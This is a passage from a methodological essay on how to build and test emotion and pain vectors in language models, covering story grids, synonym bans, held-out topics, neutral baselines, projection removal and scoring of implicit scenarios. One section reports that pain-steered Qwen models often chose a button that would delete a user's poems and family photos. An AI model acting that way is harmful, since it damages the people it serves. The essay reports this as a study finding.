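where I is the variance due to combinations and S is the variance between stories in a cell. The formula treats the topics as a sample from all the topics the researchers might have chosen, which is the right view if they want a vector that works beyond their own list.

Suppose I and S are both 1, and each concept has 100 stories. Spreading them over 100 topics gives a variance of 0.02. Using 25 topics with four stories each gives 0.05, and 10 topics with ten stories each gives 0.11. For a fixed number of stories, more topics are better, at least until the designers run out of distinct topics.

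Under the same assumption, Anthropic's twelve stories per cell seem to be more than most studies need. Using one story per cell instead would shrink the corpus by 92% and raise the variance from 0.011 to 0.02. If stories in a cell vary much more than assumed, extra stories reduce the variance more. With S at 10, the variance is 0.018 for twelve stories and 0.11 for one.

Each cell should have two stories. With only one, the effect of the individual story can't be separated from the effect of the concept-topic combination, so S can't be measured, and a single unusable story leaves its cell empty. For 171 concepts and 100 topics, two stories per cell makes 34,200 stories, a sixth of Anthropic's number. Processing them with a model the size of Gemma 2 27B would take at most about five GPU-hours at Hollowell's rate.

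A follow-up study, *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), provides some evidence on how much the particular stories matter. Hollowell ran the same 205,200 stories through six Gemma 2 models and resampled the stories 1,000 times for each model. The standard deviation of the correlation with human ratings was only 0.003 in every model for valence, and between 0.009 and 0.023 for arousal.

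Random error usually grows with the square root of the reduction in sample size. With a sixth of the stories, the standard deviations would be about 0.007 for valence and 0.02 to 0.06 for arousal, which is still good enough for most comparisons. With nine stories per emotion, they would be about 0.03 for valence and 0.10 to 0.27 for arousal. These are rough extrapolations, and the rule may fail when the vectors get very noisy. But they suggest that chance alone could explain the arousal gap of 0.24 between the Apertus and Gemma stories.

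The choice of topics sets the range of situations that the vectors cover. More than half of Anthropic's hundred topics have somebody discovering, finding or learning something, and nearly all concern family, friends, neighbors, school or work. *Reading Between The Lines* uses 25 new topics of a similar kind, such as a resignation letter that a manager never submitted. It uses many unrelated topics to keep an emotion's direction from capturing one recurring subject. The discoveries and everyday settings are common to all the concepts, so they cancel in the vectors. However, a vector built entirely on everyday surprises might work less well on a battlefield or in a debugging session, and a grid can't be used to detect that. Designers who expect to use a probe in such settings should write topics for them.

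### The ban on naming the concept

Anthropic's ban on the emotion word also covers "any direct synonyms of it", and *Reading Between The Lines* reuses that wording. Without the ban, the word "furious" would appear in most of the furious stories and few of the others, so the vector would partly detect the word. Later sections cover how violations affect the vectors and whether the ban is enough when every story obeys it.

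As worded, the ban is hard to check because "direct synonyms" has no agreed boundary. Anthropic's list includes "afraid", "frightened" and "scared", so it's unclear whether a story for "scared" may call its character afraid. Hollowell found no uses of the emotion's own label or its obvious variants in his 300 stories, but he doesn't report a check for synonyms. Even for the label, finding no cases in 300 stories is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%, or some 2,000 stories in the whole corpus.

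It is better to list the forbidden words for each concept before generating the stories. The list for "scared" might include scare, scary, afraid, fear, frightened and terrified. A short program can then check every story, and anyone who builds a second corpus can apply the same rule.

### Length and timing

The stories must be long enough to leave tokens to average after the extraction skips the opening ones. Sofroniew and colleagues skip the first 49 tokens, or around 37 English words. *Amygdala Training Stories* sets a length of roughly 40 to 120 words, so its shortest stories would leave only about four tokens under that rule. The stories in *Reading Between The Lines* are two to four paragraphs long and would leave plenty.

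Keeping every story within a narrow range, such as 130 to 170 words, avoids averaging over very short texts and prevents length from varying with the concept. If sleepy stories ran to 80 words and hysterical ones to 200, the averages would come from different positions in the text, and anything a model represents differently late in a passage would affect both vectors. The arithmetic is the same as in the hospital example, with late position in the text taking the place of the hospital topic.

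The emotion also has to be apparent by the time averaging starts. If a story spends 100 words on a quiet breakfast before the bad news arrives, most of what it adds to the average will come from the breakfast scene. Designers can ask for the character's state to be clear by the end of the second sentence and to last until the final one, which also rules out stories that pass from dread to relief. The guidelines for *Amygdala Training Stories* similarly require a single clear emotion in each paragraph, and allow another only if it serves the main one. Any cutoff in tokens falls at a different word for different models, a problem covered in the section on running one corpus through several models.

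### The viewpoint character

Anthropic's prompt specifies that the story follows a character who feels the emotion. Without this instruction, an "angry" story might be told by the frightened child of an angry father, and much of the text would be about fear. Hollowell coded for stories in which someone other than the viewpoint character feels the emotion, and for stories in which a stronger emotion overshadows the intended one.

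Stories about some concepts unavoidably mix in a second character's state. A compassionate character needs somebody to feel compassion for, usually a person in distress, and a spiteful one needs a victim, so the vectors for these concepts will probably also reflect the other person's state. Designers can at least record which concepts require a second character, so that nobody later mistakes a similarity between "compassionate" and "sad" for a discovery about the model.

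The mix of first- and third-person narration should also be the same for every concept. Anthropic prompted for "a mix of third-person narration and first-person narration" across the stories in a batch but set no proportions. If 70% of the nervous stories and 40% of the smug ones were in the first person, the difference between the two concept vectors would include a first-person direction with weight 0.3. With two stories per cell, one can be in the first person and the other in the third, which makes the weight exactly 0. Designers can control tense in the same way, and assign the character's age, gender and name from one list for all concepts.

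### Held-out topics

To test whether a vector has captured a concept, researchers need stories that were not used to build it. Holding out stories at random is not enough. In a grid with twelve stories for each combination of topic and emotion, a randomly chosen test story will usually share its combination with about ten of the stories used to build the vector. A probe could then pass by recognizing how the generator writes envy in stories about fences, even if the vector has not captured envy in general.

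The remedy is to set aside whole topics for testing, and to use the same ones for every concept. If the hospital topics were set aside for "angry" and the office topics for "calm", the stories left for building the vectors would have the imbalance that the grid is meant to prevent. The test would also be unfair, because the two concepts would be tested on different topics.

Holding out 20 of 100 topics leaves 80 for building the vectors, which raises the variance in the formula above by a quarter. With 171 concepts and two stories for each pair of concept and topic, the held-out topics provide 6,840 test stories. A computer can draw the 20 at random, but someone should first group similar topics so that each group stays together. Anthropic's list has two topics about finding a bucket list, two about a childhood bully and two about losing a childhood home. If stories on one bucket-list topic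 were used to build the vectors and stories on the other to test them, the test would be easier than one on a new topic.

*Reading Between The Lines* tests its emotion vectors on 40 held-out stories per emotion. The correct emotion ranked 3.9 on average among the 23 by probe score, compared with 12 by chance. The paper doesn't state whether those stories used new topics, so the figure could overstate how well the vectors would do in unfamiliar situations.

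Held-out topics give an unbiased score only if researchers don't use them to make any choices. If researchers try thirty layers and keep the one that scores best on the held-out stories, that layer's score is biased. They can instead choose the layer using the 80 construction topics, by building vectors from some of those topics and testing them on the rest.

### The concept list changes the result

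Removing one word from the list moves the other vectors, as the earlier "sleepy" example showed. It has a larger effect on results that describe the whole set, such as whether the set's second principal component tracks arousal.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, built vectors for the 27 emotion labels of GoEmotions, using last-token activations from comments that carried exactly one label. In Llama 3.1 8B, the first component correlated with the valence scores at r = 0.89. For arousal, the best single component reached only 0.54, while a weighted combination of several reached 0.87.

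The scores in that comparison were the model's own ratings of the 27 words. The combination fit human ratings even better, at 0.95. But a regression that combines several components can fit 27 points well partly by chance. When Sun and colleagues projected 44,728 separate words onto their axes, the correlation with human ratings was 0.71 at best for valence and only 0.23 for arousal. They point out that arousal depends on a situation, which an isolated word lacks.

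When Hollowell cut his own list to random sets of 27 emotions, the median arousal correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.43. The result depended heavily on which words he drew, with the middle half of the correlations running from 0.19 to 0.65. In two out of three sets, arousal no longer lined up with the second component.

He also checked two other explanations for the gap between 0.67 and 0.54. The correlation on the full list was still 0.62 without the neutral cleanup, and it was 0.64 with the human ratings that Sun and colleagues used, which cover 161 of his words. The short list may still not be the only cause. The comments Sun and colleagues used also lack shared topics, and their 0.54 is for the best of all the components, while Hollowell's 0.43 is for the second one specifically.

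Arousal probably shifts with the word list because several components explain similar amounts of variance. In Hollowell's full set, the second accounts for 13.4% and the third for 11.6%. When two components are this close, almost any pair of perpendicular directions in the plane they span would describe the data about as well, and a small change in the word list can rotate one into the other. Valence stays in place because the first component accounts for 26.7%, far more than the second.

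Very short emotion lists make correlations imprecise. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compares 21 sets of vectors for six emotions. The median correlation between the first component and human valence ratings is 0.90, but the correlations range from 0.47 to 0.98. With six points, the 95% confidence interval around 0.90 runs from about 0.3 to 0.99. Fourteen of the 21 vector sets have a correlation above 0.8 for valence on at least one set of human ratings, and four do for arousal.

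A long list doesn't guarantee an arousal axis either. *Gemotions* uses all 171 emotions, but its second component runs from stubborn and vindictive to serene and peaceful, and its developer concludes that this doesn't map cleanly onto arousal. Its second and third components are even closer in size, explaining 11.7% and 10.2% of the variance two-thirds of the way through the model. Hollowell found that the arousal correlation ranged from 0.36 to 0.67 even among the six Gemma 2 models given identical stories for the same 171 emotions, while the valence correlation stayed between 0.71 and 0.78.

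The mix of words matters as well as their number. When Hollowell sorted the 171 emotions into ten families, 29 fell into fear and overwhelm and four into weariness. Each word counts once in the grand mean, so the fear family has about seven times the weight of the weary one. Adding another synonym for "scared" would shift every vector slightly further from fear. Designers who write their own list can limit near-synonyms, or average within each family before averaging across families.

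Publishing each concept's average activation m(c) from before any subtraction makes studies easier to compare. Researchers with a shorter list can then recompute the grand mean and refit the components for both models, using only the concepts that both studies include.

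## Neutral texts and matched controls

A grid supplies stories that contain a concept, but researchers also need texts that lack it. They can use these texts as a baseline by subtracting the average activation on them from the average on the concept stories. They can also find the directions along which activations on these texts vary most, and remove those directions from the concept vector. Finally, they can write texts that match the concept stories in everything except the concept, and check whether the vector tells the two apart.

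Papers call all of these texts "neutral" or "controls", but each purpose needs a different kind of text. Five hundred nearly identical weather reports would make a very steady baseline, but they would contain almost no variation to remove and would not work as matched controls for a story about a broken arm.

Most of the emotion studies use neutral texts only for the removal step. Sofroniew and colleagues, Hollowell and the *Gemotions* project all subtract the average over the 171 emotions, so their baselines include no neutral texts. Van der Ben and colleagues give a formula that has the removal step but no subtraction.

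In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) extracted pain vectors from 25 open-weight models that all read the same sentences. They subtracted the average of the control sentences, removed the main directions along which the control sentences vary, and then measured how well the vector separates pain from those same controls.

### Choosing a baseline

Write n for the average activation on neutral texts, and keep m(c) for the average on concept c and g for the average over all concepts. Then

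m(c) − n = [m(c) − g] + [g − n]

The last bracket is the same for every concept. It contains whatever the emotional stories share and the neutral texts lack, such as a character who experiences an event.

This extra term doesn't affect some results. Principal component analysis begins by subtracting the average of the vectors, which removes the term, so the correlations with human valence and arousal stay the same. The missing subtraction therefore doesn't affect the correlations that van der Ben and colleagues report.

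Cosine similarities depend on the baseline. With a neutral baseline, every emotion vector includes the term g − n, so even joy and misery can look somewhat alike because both are emotional. A similarity table built on a neutral baseline therefore can't be compared with one built on the grand mean.

The advantage of the neutral baseline is that m(c) − n doesn't depend on which other concepts are on the list. It also works for a single concept, when there is no list to average over. If researchers publish n along with every m(c), others can use either baseline.

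### How many directions the removal step takes out

The removal step deletes the largest components of the neutral activations until the deleted components account for 50% of the variance, so the number deleted depends on the neutral texts.

If each text contributes one averaged activation, N texts have at most N − 1 components. The largest k components always cover at least k / (N − 1) of the variance, so the step never needs more than about N / 2 components. It will usually need far fewer, because a few components tend to hold most of the variance. The last column of the table shows an invented case in which the i-th largest component has 1/i of the variance of the largest.

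| Study | Texts used for removal | Most components the threshold can need | Components in the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Ben and colleagues | 40 stories | 20 | 5 |
| Tagliabue and colleagues | 100 control sentences | 50 | 7 |
| Hollowell | 500 dialogues, five per topic | 250 | 17 |
| *Gemotions* | 1,200 dialogues, twelve per topic | 600 | 26 |

The same threshold can mean removing a little in one study and a lot in another. With only 40 texts, the components will also partly reflect quirks of those texts.

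Adding variety to the neutral set can even make the cleanup remove fewer directions. Suppose the texts vary along eight unrelated directions, each with variance 1. The threshold then removes four of them. If someone translates half the texts into French, and language adds a ninth direction with variance 10, that direction alone accounts for 10/18, or 56%, of the total variance. The cleanup stops after removing it and leaves the other eight in the vectors.

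A coding detail can have the same effect. Hollowell and *Gemotions* both compute the components by singular value decomposition, which yields principal components only if the programmer first subtracts the average neutral activation. Without this step, the first direction points almost the same way as the average, which can be large enough to pass the 50% mark alone.

The number of components removed will also differ between models, even when the neutral texts are identical. In a model like the base version of Gemma-3 1B, whose activations nearly all point the same way, one or two components might reach the threshold. Researchers should therefore report the number for every model and layer, and repeat the main comparison with the same number removed from each model.

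On Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell found that removing the directions along which neutral dialogues vary eliminated 18% of the variance of the raw vectors. If each dialogue supplied one activation, he removed at most 250 of 4,608 directions, and removing 250 random directions would have eliminated only about 5%. The emotion vectors evidently overlap with the directions he removed. The 18% wasn't necessarily contamination, though, because a model's activations may vary mostly along a small set of directions whatever the text is about.

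The published findings barely depend on the removal step. The qualitative results of Sofroniew and colleagues held without it, and in Hollowell's data it added only 0.05 to the arousal correlation and 0.04 to the correlation between a vector's length and its position on the valence component. But differences between models can be just as small, so a comparison needs the same neutral texts and removal procedure for every model.

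### What removal can erase

Removal can also delete part of the concept, as it did in the earlier example where "calm" and "sleepy" became identical. Emotionally neutral texts still differ in pace and urgency. A dialogue about catching a connecting flight is brisker than one about repotting a fern. If briskness is one of the main components, removing it also removes something close to arousal, and a researcher might conclude that the model doesn't represent arousal. Hollowell's arousal correlation rose slightly, which suggests that this didn't happen with his dialogues, but it could happen with another neutral set.

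RSA compares the cosines between concept vectors across models, and Tagliabue and colleagues show how much these cosines can depend on the choice of control texts. They built vectors for fear, negative emotion and negative events. When they removed only the components of neutral sentences from these vectors, the cosine was 0.73 between negative emotion and negative events, and 0.68 between fear and negative emotion. When they removed the components of all their control sentences, the values fell to 0.40 and 0.42. The full set of controls also includes frightening and infuriating sentences, so unpleasantness is probably one of its main directions, and removing it would take away much of what the three vectors had in common.

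Researchers can check for this kind of damage by scoring the stories on held-out topics with both the raw and the cleaned vectors. If the cleaned vectors are worse at telling "calm" stories from "sleepy" ones, the step has removed a real difference. They can also report how much of each vector's squared length the step removed, since one concept's vector could lose half even when the average is 18%.

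The format of the neutral texts matters too. Sofroniew and colleagues, Hollowell and *Gemotions* all used assistant dialogues to clean vectors built from stories. This can remove only what varies in the dialogues. First-person narration, scene-setting and slammed doors vary from story to story but are rare or absent in the dialogues, so any imbalance in them stays in the vectors. The dialogues may also vary in how patient or accommodating the assistant sounds, and removing that variation could weaken the vectors for "patient" and "kind".

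Neutral dialogues are still useful because Sofroniew and colleagues later applied their probes to conversations with an assistant, and a probe is steadier if it is unaffected by the ways ordinary conversations differ. Neutral stories, such as those of van der Ben and colleagues, are needed for a different purpose, which is to remove what the stories put into a vector.

### The controls in the pain study

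For a single concept like pain, the choice of controls largely determines what the vector measures. Tagliabue and colleagues' core set has 200 sentences, twenty in each of ten categories. Five categories describe pain: physical, psychological (such as grief), social (such as humiliation), moral (being forced to act against one's values) and cognitive (such as repeated failure). The other five each share one property with pain. The team later added four separate sets, each with a first-person and a third-person version, and each version has 100 or 200 sentences.

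| Control | Content | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | Threat without harm | The vector detects danger |
| Negative emotion | Mainly anger and disgust | It detects any unpleasant feeling |
| Negative world state | Things going badly, such as taxes | It detects bad news |
| Bodily sensation | Sunlight on the skin, a weighted blanket | It detects talk about bodies |
| Neutral | Plain statements, such as a train arriving | It detects any vivid or personal content |
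| Arousal (added) | Intense positive experiences | It detects intensity |
| Random (added) | Facts and everyday activities | It separates pain only from the original neutral sentences |
| Numb (added) | Injuries that cause no pain | It detects injury |
| Sadness (added) | Low mood without pain or injury | It detects sadness |

The team wrote two versions of the core set, one with free wording and one with a rigid template in which only one or two key words change between categories. They ran both versions through each of the 25 models (2 to 72 billion parameters), so every model has two pain vectors.

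The team scored each vector by the probability that a random pain sentence scores higher on it than a random control. On sentences not used to build the vector, this probability was 0.91 to 1.00 for the free sentences (median 0.98) and 0.85 to 0.94 for the templated ones. The smallest models did about as well as the largest. All the models read the same sentences, so differences in the texts can't explain this similarity, but the scores were so close to the maximum that the models had little room to differ. Comparing models would require harder controls.

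The higher score for free wording may mean that natural sentences convey pain more clearly, or that they differ from the controls in more ways. Tight matching also has a drawback, because the whole difference between two categories then depends on a couple of words. The vector from the templated sentences favors words such as "burning" and "excruciating", while the vector from the freely worded ones favors "worthless", "shame" and "rejected".

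The numb sentences come closest to matching the pain sentences, because they keep the injury but remove the pain. In every model they scored below the pain sentences but above all the controls without injury, so the vector responds somewhat to injury as well. The gap between the numb sentences and the other controls appeared mostly at the last token, where the team took its main readings, and it shrank when they averaged over all the tokens.

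Sadness overlapped with pain more than the core controls did, with a cosine of 0.38 to the free-wording vector. No control set covers shame or guilt. The social and moral pain sentences probably convey both, and the vector raises the probability of both words, so it may partly measure shame. Tagliabue and colleagues acknowledge that their controls may miss a broader range of emotions.

### How the baseline decides whether pain resembles fear

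The first version of the paper, from September 2026, reported that the pain vectors were nearly at right angles to fear and to negative feeling in general. The free-wording vector had a cosine of only 0.12 with fear. But the team had built the pain vector against all five control categories, including fear, and the fear vector against neutral sentences alone.

An invented example shows how the baseline and the removal step can change the cosine between the pain and fear vectors, even when the model and texts stay the same. Suppose each activation has two numbers, the first measuring how unpleasant a text is and the second how painful. The average activations are (0, 0) for neutral texts, (4, 0) for fear and (4, 3) for pain. Measured from the neutral texts, the pain vector is (4, 3), and its cosine with fear is 0.8. Measured from the average of fear and neutral, which is (2, 0), the pain vector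 is (2, 3), and the cosine falls to 0.55. These two controls vary only in unpleasantness, so the removal step deletes that direction, which leaves a pain vector of (0, 3) and a cosine of 0.

For the second version, the team recomputed the cosines with other constructions. With a common neutral baseline, the cosine between the free-wording pain vector and the fear vector is 0.58. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports a similar dependence on the construction in averaged static word vectors, so the effect isn't specific to language models.

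The third version also corrects the cosine between the two pain vectors on the common neutral baseline from 0.60 to 0.92, which changes how to read the 0.58. The earlier value would have made pain about as close to fear as to itself in different wording. With the corrected value, pain still overlaps substantially with fear, but the two pain vectors are much closer to each other than either is to fear. Tagliabue and colleagues now describe pain as having a component shared with fear and negative emotion, and a distinct remainder.

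Both constructions are valid. A vector built against mixed controls should be the better probe for telling pain from fear. To measure how similar a model's representations of pain and fear are, researchers need to build both vectors with the same baseline and the same removal sample.

### Changing one thing at a time

The later versions also show how much a closely matched comparison can change a conclusion. Tagliabue and colleagues had the models read 420 short conversations and scored each conversation on the pain vectors, in standard deviations from each model's average. Conversations in which the user mistreats the model averaged 0.43, and those in which the user is suffering averaged −0.60. They took this as evidence that the vector represents pain as the model's own. However, the two groups differ in subject matter as well as in who the victim is, since the first consists largely of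 hostility and pressure and the second of grief, illness and abuse.

The third version uses 60 hostile messages from three categories, rewritten to target the user instead of the model, so that "You're an idiot" becomes "I'm an idiot". The original messages score about 1.1 above the conversations with suffering users, but only about 0.45 above the rewritten versions. In 19 of the pairs, the rewriting changed slightly more than just the target. Without those pairs, the difference is 0.39. So the target matters, but more than half of the original gap seems to come from what the messages are about. Another 60 messages, which praise or comfort the model, average −0.03, so being addressed directly isn't enough to raise the score.

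A matched comparison had an even larger effect on the paper's main behavioral claim. In the first version, Qwen 2.5 models with the pain vector added to their activations often pressed a button labeled as relieving their pain, even when the label said it would also harm the user. The team had fine-tuned these models not to deny having internal states. This result suggested the models were seeking relief.

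In the second version, the team removed the promise of relief from the button's label and kept the harm. With steering, the 32-billion-parameter model chose the button 75% of the time when the label mentioned only deleting the user's poems and family photos, compared with 55% when it also included the promise of relief. Without steering, the model never chose the button. The promise of relief therefore can't explain the choice, and the paper's subtitle changed from models that "Act to Relieve It" to models that "Act on It".

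### A specification for the neutral set

The simplest way to get a suitable neutral set is to add "neutral" to the grid as one more concept. The same generator writes stories about a character who feels nothing in particular, with the same topics, length, and mix of first- and third-person narration as the other stories. Five stories on each of 100 topics add 500 stories, or about 1.5%, to a corpus of 34,200.

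Some topics will be hard to write about neutrally. A neutral story about an eviction notice has to stick to procedure, such as the tenant checking the date and looking up a phone number. If the screening rejects a story, the designers should replace it with another on the same topic. Otherwise the hard topics will gradually disappear from the neutral set but remain in the others.

Screening should begin with the lists of forbidden words for all the concepts. Human readers, or a language model that is not one of the subject models, can then rate the neutral stories blind, mixed in with ordinary ones. Screening with a subject model's own vectors would be circular. What counts as neutral also depends on the concept. An emotionally flat story that mentions a sore back is neutral enough for a study of emotion but not for a study of pain.

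Researchers who want to use their probes on conversations can add a second neutral set, made up of dialogues on the same topics, and report results with each set separately. Matched controls should be kept separate from both the baseline and the removal sample, so that the vector hasn't been adjusted to them before the test. For pain, a pair might describe the same fall from a ladder, with and without an anesthetic.

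The neutral stories need the same topic split as the other stories. If 20 of the 100 topics are for testing, the 400 neutral stories on the other 80 provide the baseline and the components to remove. Using all 500 to find those components would remove directions specific to the test topics from every vector, which would make the test easier than one on new topics. The 100 neutral stories on the test topics can show how high a probe scores on unfamiliar topics when the concept is absent.

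## Scenarios that imply a concept without naming it

Researchers can use held-out topics and matched controls to check that a vector works on new stories. The vector may still depend on features of fiction, such as named characters and a narrator who describes clenched hands. To find out, they need to test it on another kind of text.

Sofroniew and colleagues trained a probe to recognize 15 emotions in invented dialogues, including some in which a speaker hid the emotion or discussed something unrelated. On a held-out tenth of the dialogues, its accuracy ranged from 39% to 83% depending on the type of dialogue, well above the 6.7% expected from guessing. But it failed on ordinary documents, where the passages it scored highest had little discernible emotional content. They suspect that the probe had learned quirks of the invented dialogues.

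They also ran their story-based vectors over ordinary documents, and the top passages showed the right emotions. But these documents have no emotion labels, so this check provides examples without a success rate. On Gemma 2 27B, however, Hollowell found that most of the top passages for "desperate" and "surprised" had no relevant emotion. The vectors peaked on words like "don't" and on citations, and a patent for a combustion engine ranked high for both emotions.

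Implicit scenarios are short prompts, each written to imply a specific concept without naming it, and they differ in format from the stories. Researchers can use them to calculate a success rate if they decide what counts as a success.

### The original twelve prompts

The twelve scenarios that Sofroniew and colleagues published are messages from a user to an AI assistant.

| Intended emotion | What the user describes | Last character |
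|---|---|---|
| Happy | A daughter's first steps | ? |
| Inspired | A documentary about people who rebuilt their lives | ? |
| Loving | Thirty years of marriage | ? |
| Proud | A son who graduated top of his class despite learning disabilities | ? |
| Calm | Tea and rain on a quiet afternoon | ? |
| Desperate | Long unemployment, no savings and an eviction notice | . |
| Angry | A coworker promoted for the user's work | . |
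| Guilty | A mother's forgotten birthday | . |
| Sad | The death of a dog | . |
| Afraid | A break-in under way and a dying phone | ? |
| Nervous | Tomorrow's interview for a dream job | . |
| Surprised | A best friend's invented life story | ? |

The team put each message in a transcript and measured the activation at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. They computed the cosine similarity between this activation and each of the twelve emotion vectors. In the 12-by-12 chart of results, the highest values are mostly on the diagonal, which pairs each scenario with its intended emotion. The team didn't turn the chart into a score, so later studies had to make their own scoring rules.

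The prompts are less implicit than they could be. The user in the "loving" prompt feels "grateful", which is another of the 171 emotion words, and the user in the "guilty" prompt feels "terrible". Two of the situations also resemble topics from the story corpus, which include an eviction notice and a friend who lied about their job.

The pleasant and unpleasant prompts also end differently, as the last column of the table shows. All five pleasant prompts end with a question, while five of the six unpleasant ones (all but the break-in) end with a statement. If a researcher measures at the last token of the user's message, that token is a question mark for the pleasant scenarios and a period for most of the unpleasant ones. Measuring at the colon avoids this difference, but the model is still about to answer a request for gift ideas in one case and a confession in another.

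### Changing only a number

To check that the vectors respond to meaning rather than particular words, the team also wrote templates in which only a number changes. In "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", X ranges from a safe dose to a dangerous one, and the "afraid" probe's activation rises with the dose.

In a more elaborate version, a cheerful user says the pain is gone and asks for more Tylenol. The dose is either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, so the two prompts differ by one digit. At that digit, the early layers show no clear difference. In the late layers, the "terrified" probe's value is higher for the larger dose, most of all at the colon before the reply. Since the user is cheerful in both versions, the probe must be responding to the danger rather than the user's mood.

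Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the test on Llama 3.1 8B with six templates and four emotions (afraid, happy, sad and calm), for 24 combinations. In 19 of them, the probe moved in the expected direction as the number grew. In 20, the rank correlation between the number and the probe was stronger than 0.7 in either direction, so in at least one combination the probe moved strongly in the wrong direction. The report is the full account of the replication that *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* summarizes.

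The count of strong correlations is weak evidence, because the model may represent how large a number is. If its activations shift steadily in one direction as the dose rises, their projection onto almost any vector, even a random one, will also rise or fall steadily. The direction of the change is more informative. Coin-flipping would get 19 or more of the 24 directions right only 0.3% of the time, but the four emotions in a template share the same activations, so the 24 results are far from independent.

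A set of templates should include cases where a larger number is good news, such as hours of sleep, cases where it is bad news, and cases where it has no emotional significance. If a probe only tracks the size of the number, its score will rise with the number in all three.

### Nine out of twelve on Llama

Hong also ran the twelve scenarios. He counted a success when the intended emotion scored highest among the twelve probes, and got 9 of 12. The average rank of the intended emotion was 1.33, compared with 6.5 for guessing. The twelve ranks therefore add up to 16, so the three misses must be two second places and one third place.

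Hong describes the scores as cosine similarities, but in the number test they run from about −1.5 to 2.0, and a cosine must be between −1 and 1. They are probably projections that he didn't divide by the length of the activation. This wouldn't matter for the twelve scenarios, because dividing would shrink all twelve scores for a scenario by the same factor and leave their order unchanged. A bigger uncertainty is whether he standardized each probe before counting. An earlier version of his chart showed standardized scores, and standardizing would have removed a problem that Hollowell ran into.

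Nine successes are strong evidence that the vectors carry over from stories to user messages, since even four or more would occur by chance only about 1.4% of the time. But 9 of 12 is a poor estimate of how well they carry over, because its exact 95% interval runs from 43% to 95%.

The result is even less useful for comparisons. An earlier run with 1,500 stories scored 6 of 12, and Hong attributes the improvement to the larger corpus. Even if no scenario got worse, only three improved, and three changes would all go in the same direction 25% of the time by chance. The average rank also improved, from 3.17 to 1.33, which makes his explanation plausible, but twelve scenarios are too few to confirm it.

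### Zero or twelve out of twelve on Gemma

Hollowell scored the same scenarios on the base version of Gemma 2 27B, at the last token of the user's message. The intended emotion had the highest raw projection in 0 of 12 scenarios. After he subtracted each probe's average over the scenarios, the intended emotion ranked in the top 15 in all 12. He declined to report that as a result because he had chosen the second rule after the strict test failed.

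A top-15 rule makes sense only with many more than twelve probes, so he presumably ranked all 171, which would make his strict test much harder than Hong's.

| Scoring rule | Chance per scenario | Expected successes in 12 by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Highest of 12 probes (Hong) | 8.3% | 1.0 |
| Highest of 171 probes (Hollowell, strict) | 0.6% | 0.07 |
| In the top 15 of 171 probes (Hollowell, centered) | 8.8% | 1.05 |

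The 171 probes include near-synonyms. The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine of 0.987 in Gemma, so which of them scores highest on the break-in scenario is almost arbitrary, yet the result counts as a failure if it is "scared".

The top-15 rule is lenient in the opposite way. Suppose the probes could identify the right family among Hollowell's ten clusters but ranked the words within it at random. The "loving" scenario would always succeed, because its family has 8 members, and the "sad" scenario would succeed 47% of the time, because its family has 32. Such probes would average about 9 successes over the twelve scenarios.

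Guessing would match Hollowell's centered result of 12 of 12 about twice in ten trillion attempts. Trying a few rules and keeping the best can't explain a result that unlikely, so the probes almost certainly detect something. He is still right to be cautious, because picking the cutoff after seeing the ranks can make a moderate performance look perfect.

### Why some probes always score high

Hollowell traced the strict test's failure to large offsets, meaning that some probes score higher than others on every prompt. An invented example with three scenarios and four probes shows the effect.

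| Scenario | Desperate | Happy | Calm | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction notice | 3 | 4 | 0 | **9** |
| First steps | 0 | 7 | 1 | **10** |
| Tea and rain | 0 | 4 | 5 | **11** |
| *Average of the probe* | *1* | *5* | *2* | *10* |

"Patient" has the highest score every time, so the strict rule gives 0 of 3. After subtracting each probe's average, the scores become:

| Scenario | Desperate | Happy | Calm | Patient |
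|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction notice | **2** | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| First steps | −1 | **2** | −1 | 0 |
| Tea and rain | −1 | −1 | **3** | 1 |

Now the intended emotion scores highest in all three scenarios. Subtracting each scenario's average instead would not change the ranking, because every probe's score in the row would fall by the same amount. In Hollowell's data, centering the probes recovered the intended emotions, while centering the scenarios left the results unchanged.

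The offsets come from the part of the activations that all prompts share. Write x(s) for the activation on scenario s, b for the average activation over many prompts, and w(c) for the vector of concept c, scaled to length one. The score is

x(s) · w(c) = b · w(c) + [x(s) − b] · w(c)

The first term is the offset, which is the same for every scenario and can easily be larger than the second term. Gemma's activations at layer 31 have an average length of about 19,400. If most of that length is common to all prompts, a vector with a cosine of only 0.01 to the common part has an offset of nearly 200.

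Sofroniew and colleagues saw something similar in Claude, where all twelve scenarios raised the "loving" probe's score. They interpret this as the assistant's tendency to reply with empathy. An offset can have a real cause like this and still make comparisons between probes unreliable.

Researchers can estimate b from a separate set of unemotional prompts in the same format as the scenarios. Hollowell used the twelve scenarios themselves, so each centered score depends on the other eleven. Adding five frightening scenarios would raise the "afraid" probe's average and lower its centered score on the break-in, even though the model and the prompt hadn't changed.

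### Where to measure

Hollowell also blames the token position where he measured. He calls the last token of the user's message the weak position and the colon after "Assistant" the strong one, citing correlations of 0.59 and 0.87, respectively, from the original study.

Those correlations come from a different test. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight other prompts in which the user's emotion should differ from the assistant's, such as a user who plans to drive all night after more than 24 hours without sleep. They had Claude write the first 20 tokens of each reply and averaged the probe scores over those tokens. The reply scores had a correlation of 0.87 with scores at the colon and 0.59 with scores at the end of the user's message. So the colon is the better place to predict the emotion of the reply, but not necessarily to detect what the user feels.

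On those eight prompts, the scores at the two positions had a correlation of only 0.11. The choice of position therefore largely determines whose emotion the test measures. For the eviction notice, "desperate" describes the user, while a good reply would be caring. A vector that correctly represents the reply may therefore score poorly when tested at the colon.

Hong measured at the last token of the input but doesn't specify whether that token belonged to the user's message or to the opening of the assistant's turn. His 9 of 12 and Hollowell's 0 of 12 come from different models, different numbers of competing probes and possibly different token positions, so they are not a valid comparison of Llama and Gemma.

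### A larger set with matched controls

*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) is the largest published set of this kind, with 480 short texts available under an open license. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote them in the third person for eight emotions: rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance.

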